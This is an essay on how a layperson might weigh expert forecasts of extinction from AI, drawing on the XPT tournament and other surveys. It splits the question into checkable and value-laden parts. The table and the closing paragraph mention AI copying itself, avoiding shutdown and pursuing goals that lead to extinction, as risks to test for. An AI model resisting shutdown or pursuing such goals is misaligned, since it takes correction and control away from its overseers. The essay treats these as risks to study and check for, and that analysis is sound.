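The best reason to defer even to experts with no proven record on extinction is that people who refuse to defer have to rely on something else, usually their own judgement. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases as everyone else. If so, a layperson who ignores them is about as biased as they are and knows less. In the XPT, educated members of the public forecast far worse than experts or superforecasters on the questions that have been settled. Laypeople who choose which experts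 to believe may also pick the ones who say what they want to hear, and a rule of always deferring leaves less room for this.

Deferring to experts is difficult because their estimates differ widely. Superforecasters put the probability of extinction or something similar at 0.38%, AI experts in the XPT at 3%, the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 at 5%, and the concerned group at 20%. The layperson's choice of experts therefore nearly determines the answer, and they have to make that choice without expert help.

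Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". Experts in the strong sense hold many true beliefs about the main questions in their field, while experts in the weaker sense need only know the evidence and what other specialists make of it. Bengio, LeCun and the participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study are all experts on AI risk in the weaker sense. Because their answers are incompatible, at most some of them can be experts in the strong sense, and nobody can yet identify which. It is reasonable to defer to someone who has read all the arguments about what those arguments are, but there is much less reason to defer to them about which conclusion is true.

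The argument for deferring to experts is convincing on questions where they have shown that they know more than the public. They haven't shown this for a single probability of extinction, so the argument against deferring is convincing there.

### Splitting the question

A layperson can therefore break the question into parts and decide for each part whether to defer. The table does this for extinction from AI.

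| Part of the question | Kind | Whom to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Will tests show by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down? | Can be checked | AI experts and evaluators, as long as their record is better than other people's |
| Will governments pass strict rules for AI by 2030? | Can be checked | Forecasters with a good record on politics |
| Would AI far more capable than people develop goals that lead to extinction, and could it carry them out? | Cannot be checked in time | No single group |
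| How much risk is acceptable, and who should decide? | Value judgement | Nobody by virtue of technical expertise |

Splitting the question also shows where the disagreement lies. If an existential catastrophe from AI requires AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, each group's forecast is the chance of such AI multiplied by the chance that it leads to catastrophe. Dividing the medians of Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups gives a rough value for the second part:

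- concerned: 20% ÷ 88% = 23%
- sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 90% = 0.13%

The groups almost agree on the first part, which we will eventually be able to check. Nearly all of their disagreement is about the second, so better forecasts of AI's abilities would do little to reduce it.

Checkable evidence about AI progress should still change some people's estimates. After the XPT, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour, or to transform the world as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for AI experts. They had all made their original forecasts before ChatGPT existed, and AI has since advanced faster than they expected. A reader who now thinks such systems are very likely by 2070 should therefore start from 1% if they follow the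 superforecasters, or 6% if they follow the experts.

For the part of the disagreement that can't be checked, a range is a more accurate summary of what is known than an average. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a partly hidden die. One side has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and any single number would suggest knowledge that you don't have. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly like this, coming from ignorance rather than chance. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the medians alone run from 0.12% to 20%. A layperson has no good reason to exclude either end of that range, though new evidence about how AI systems behave could provide one.

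The value judgement matters more than the long argument over probabilities would suggest. One of Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that policy should be the same whether there was a 1% or a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity. In the XPT, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different global disasters. With about eight billion people alive, even the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to 30 million expected deaths:

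0.0038 × 8 billion ≈ 30 million

People can accept that sum and still disagree about how much to give up to reduce it, how much weight to give future generations, and whether a company may impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it. AI experts have no special authority on these questions.

The range may still be enough to decide what to do, depending on what an action would sacrifice. Testing whether new models try to avoid being shut down costs little, and most people would probably want it at either end of the range. Stopping AI development for decades would mean giving up cures and other benefits. Someone might support that if the probability were 20% and oppose it if it were 0.12%, so anyone making that decision can't avoid the disagreement between the two camps.
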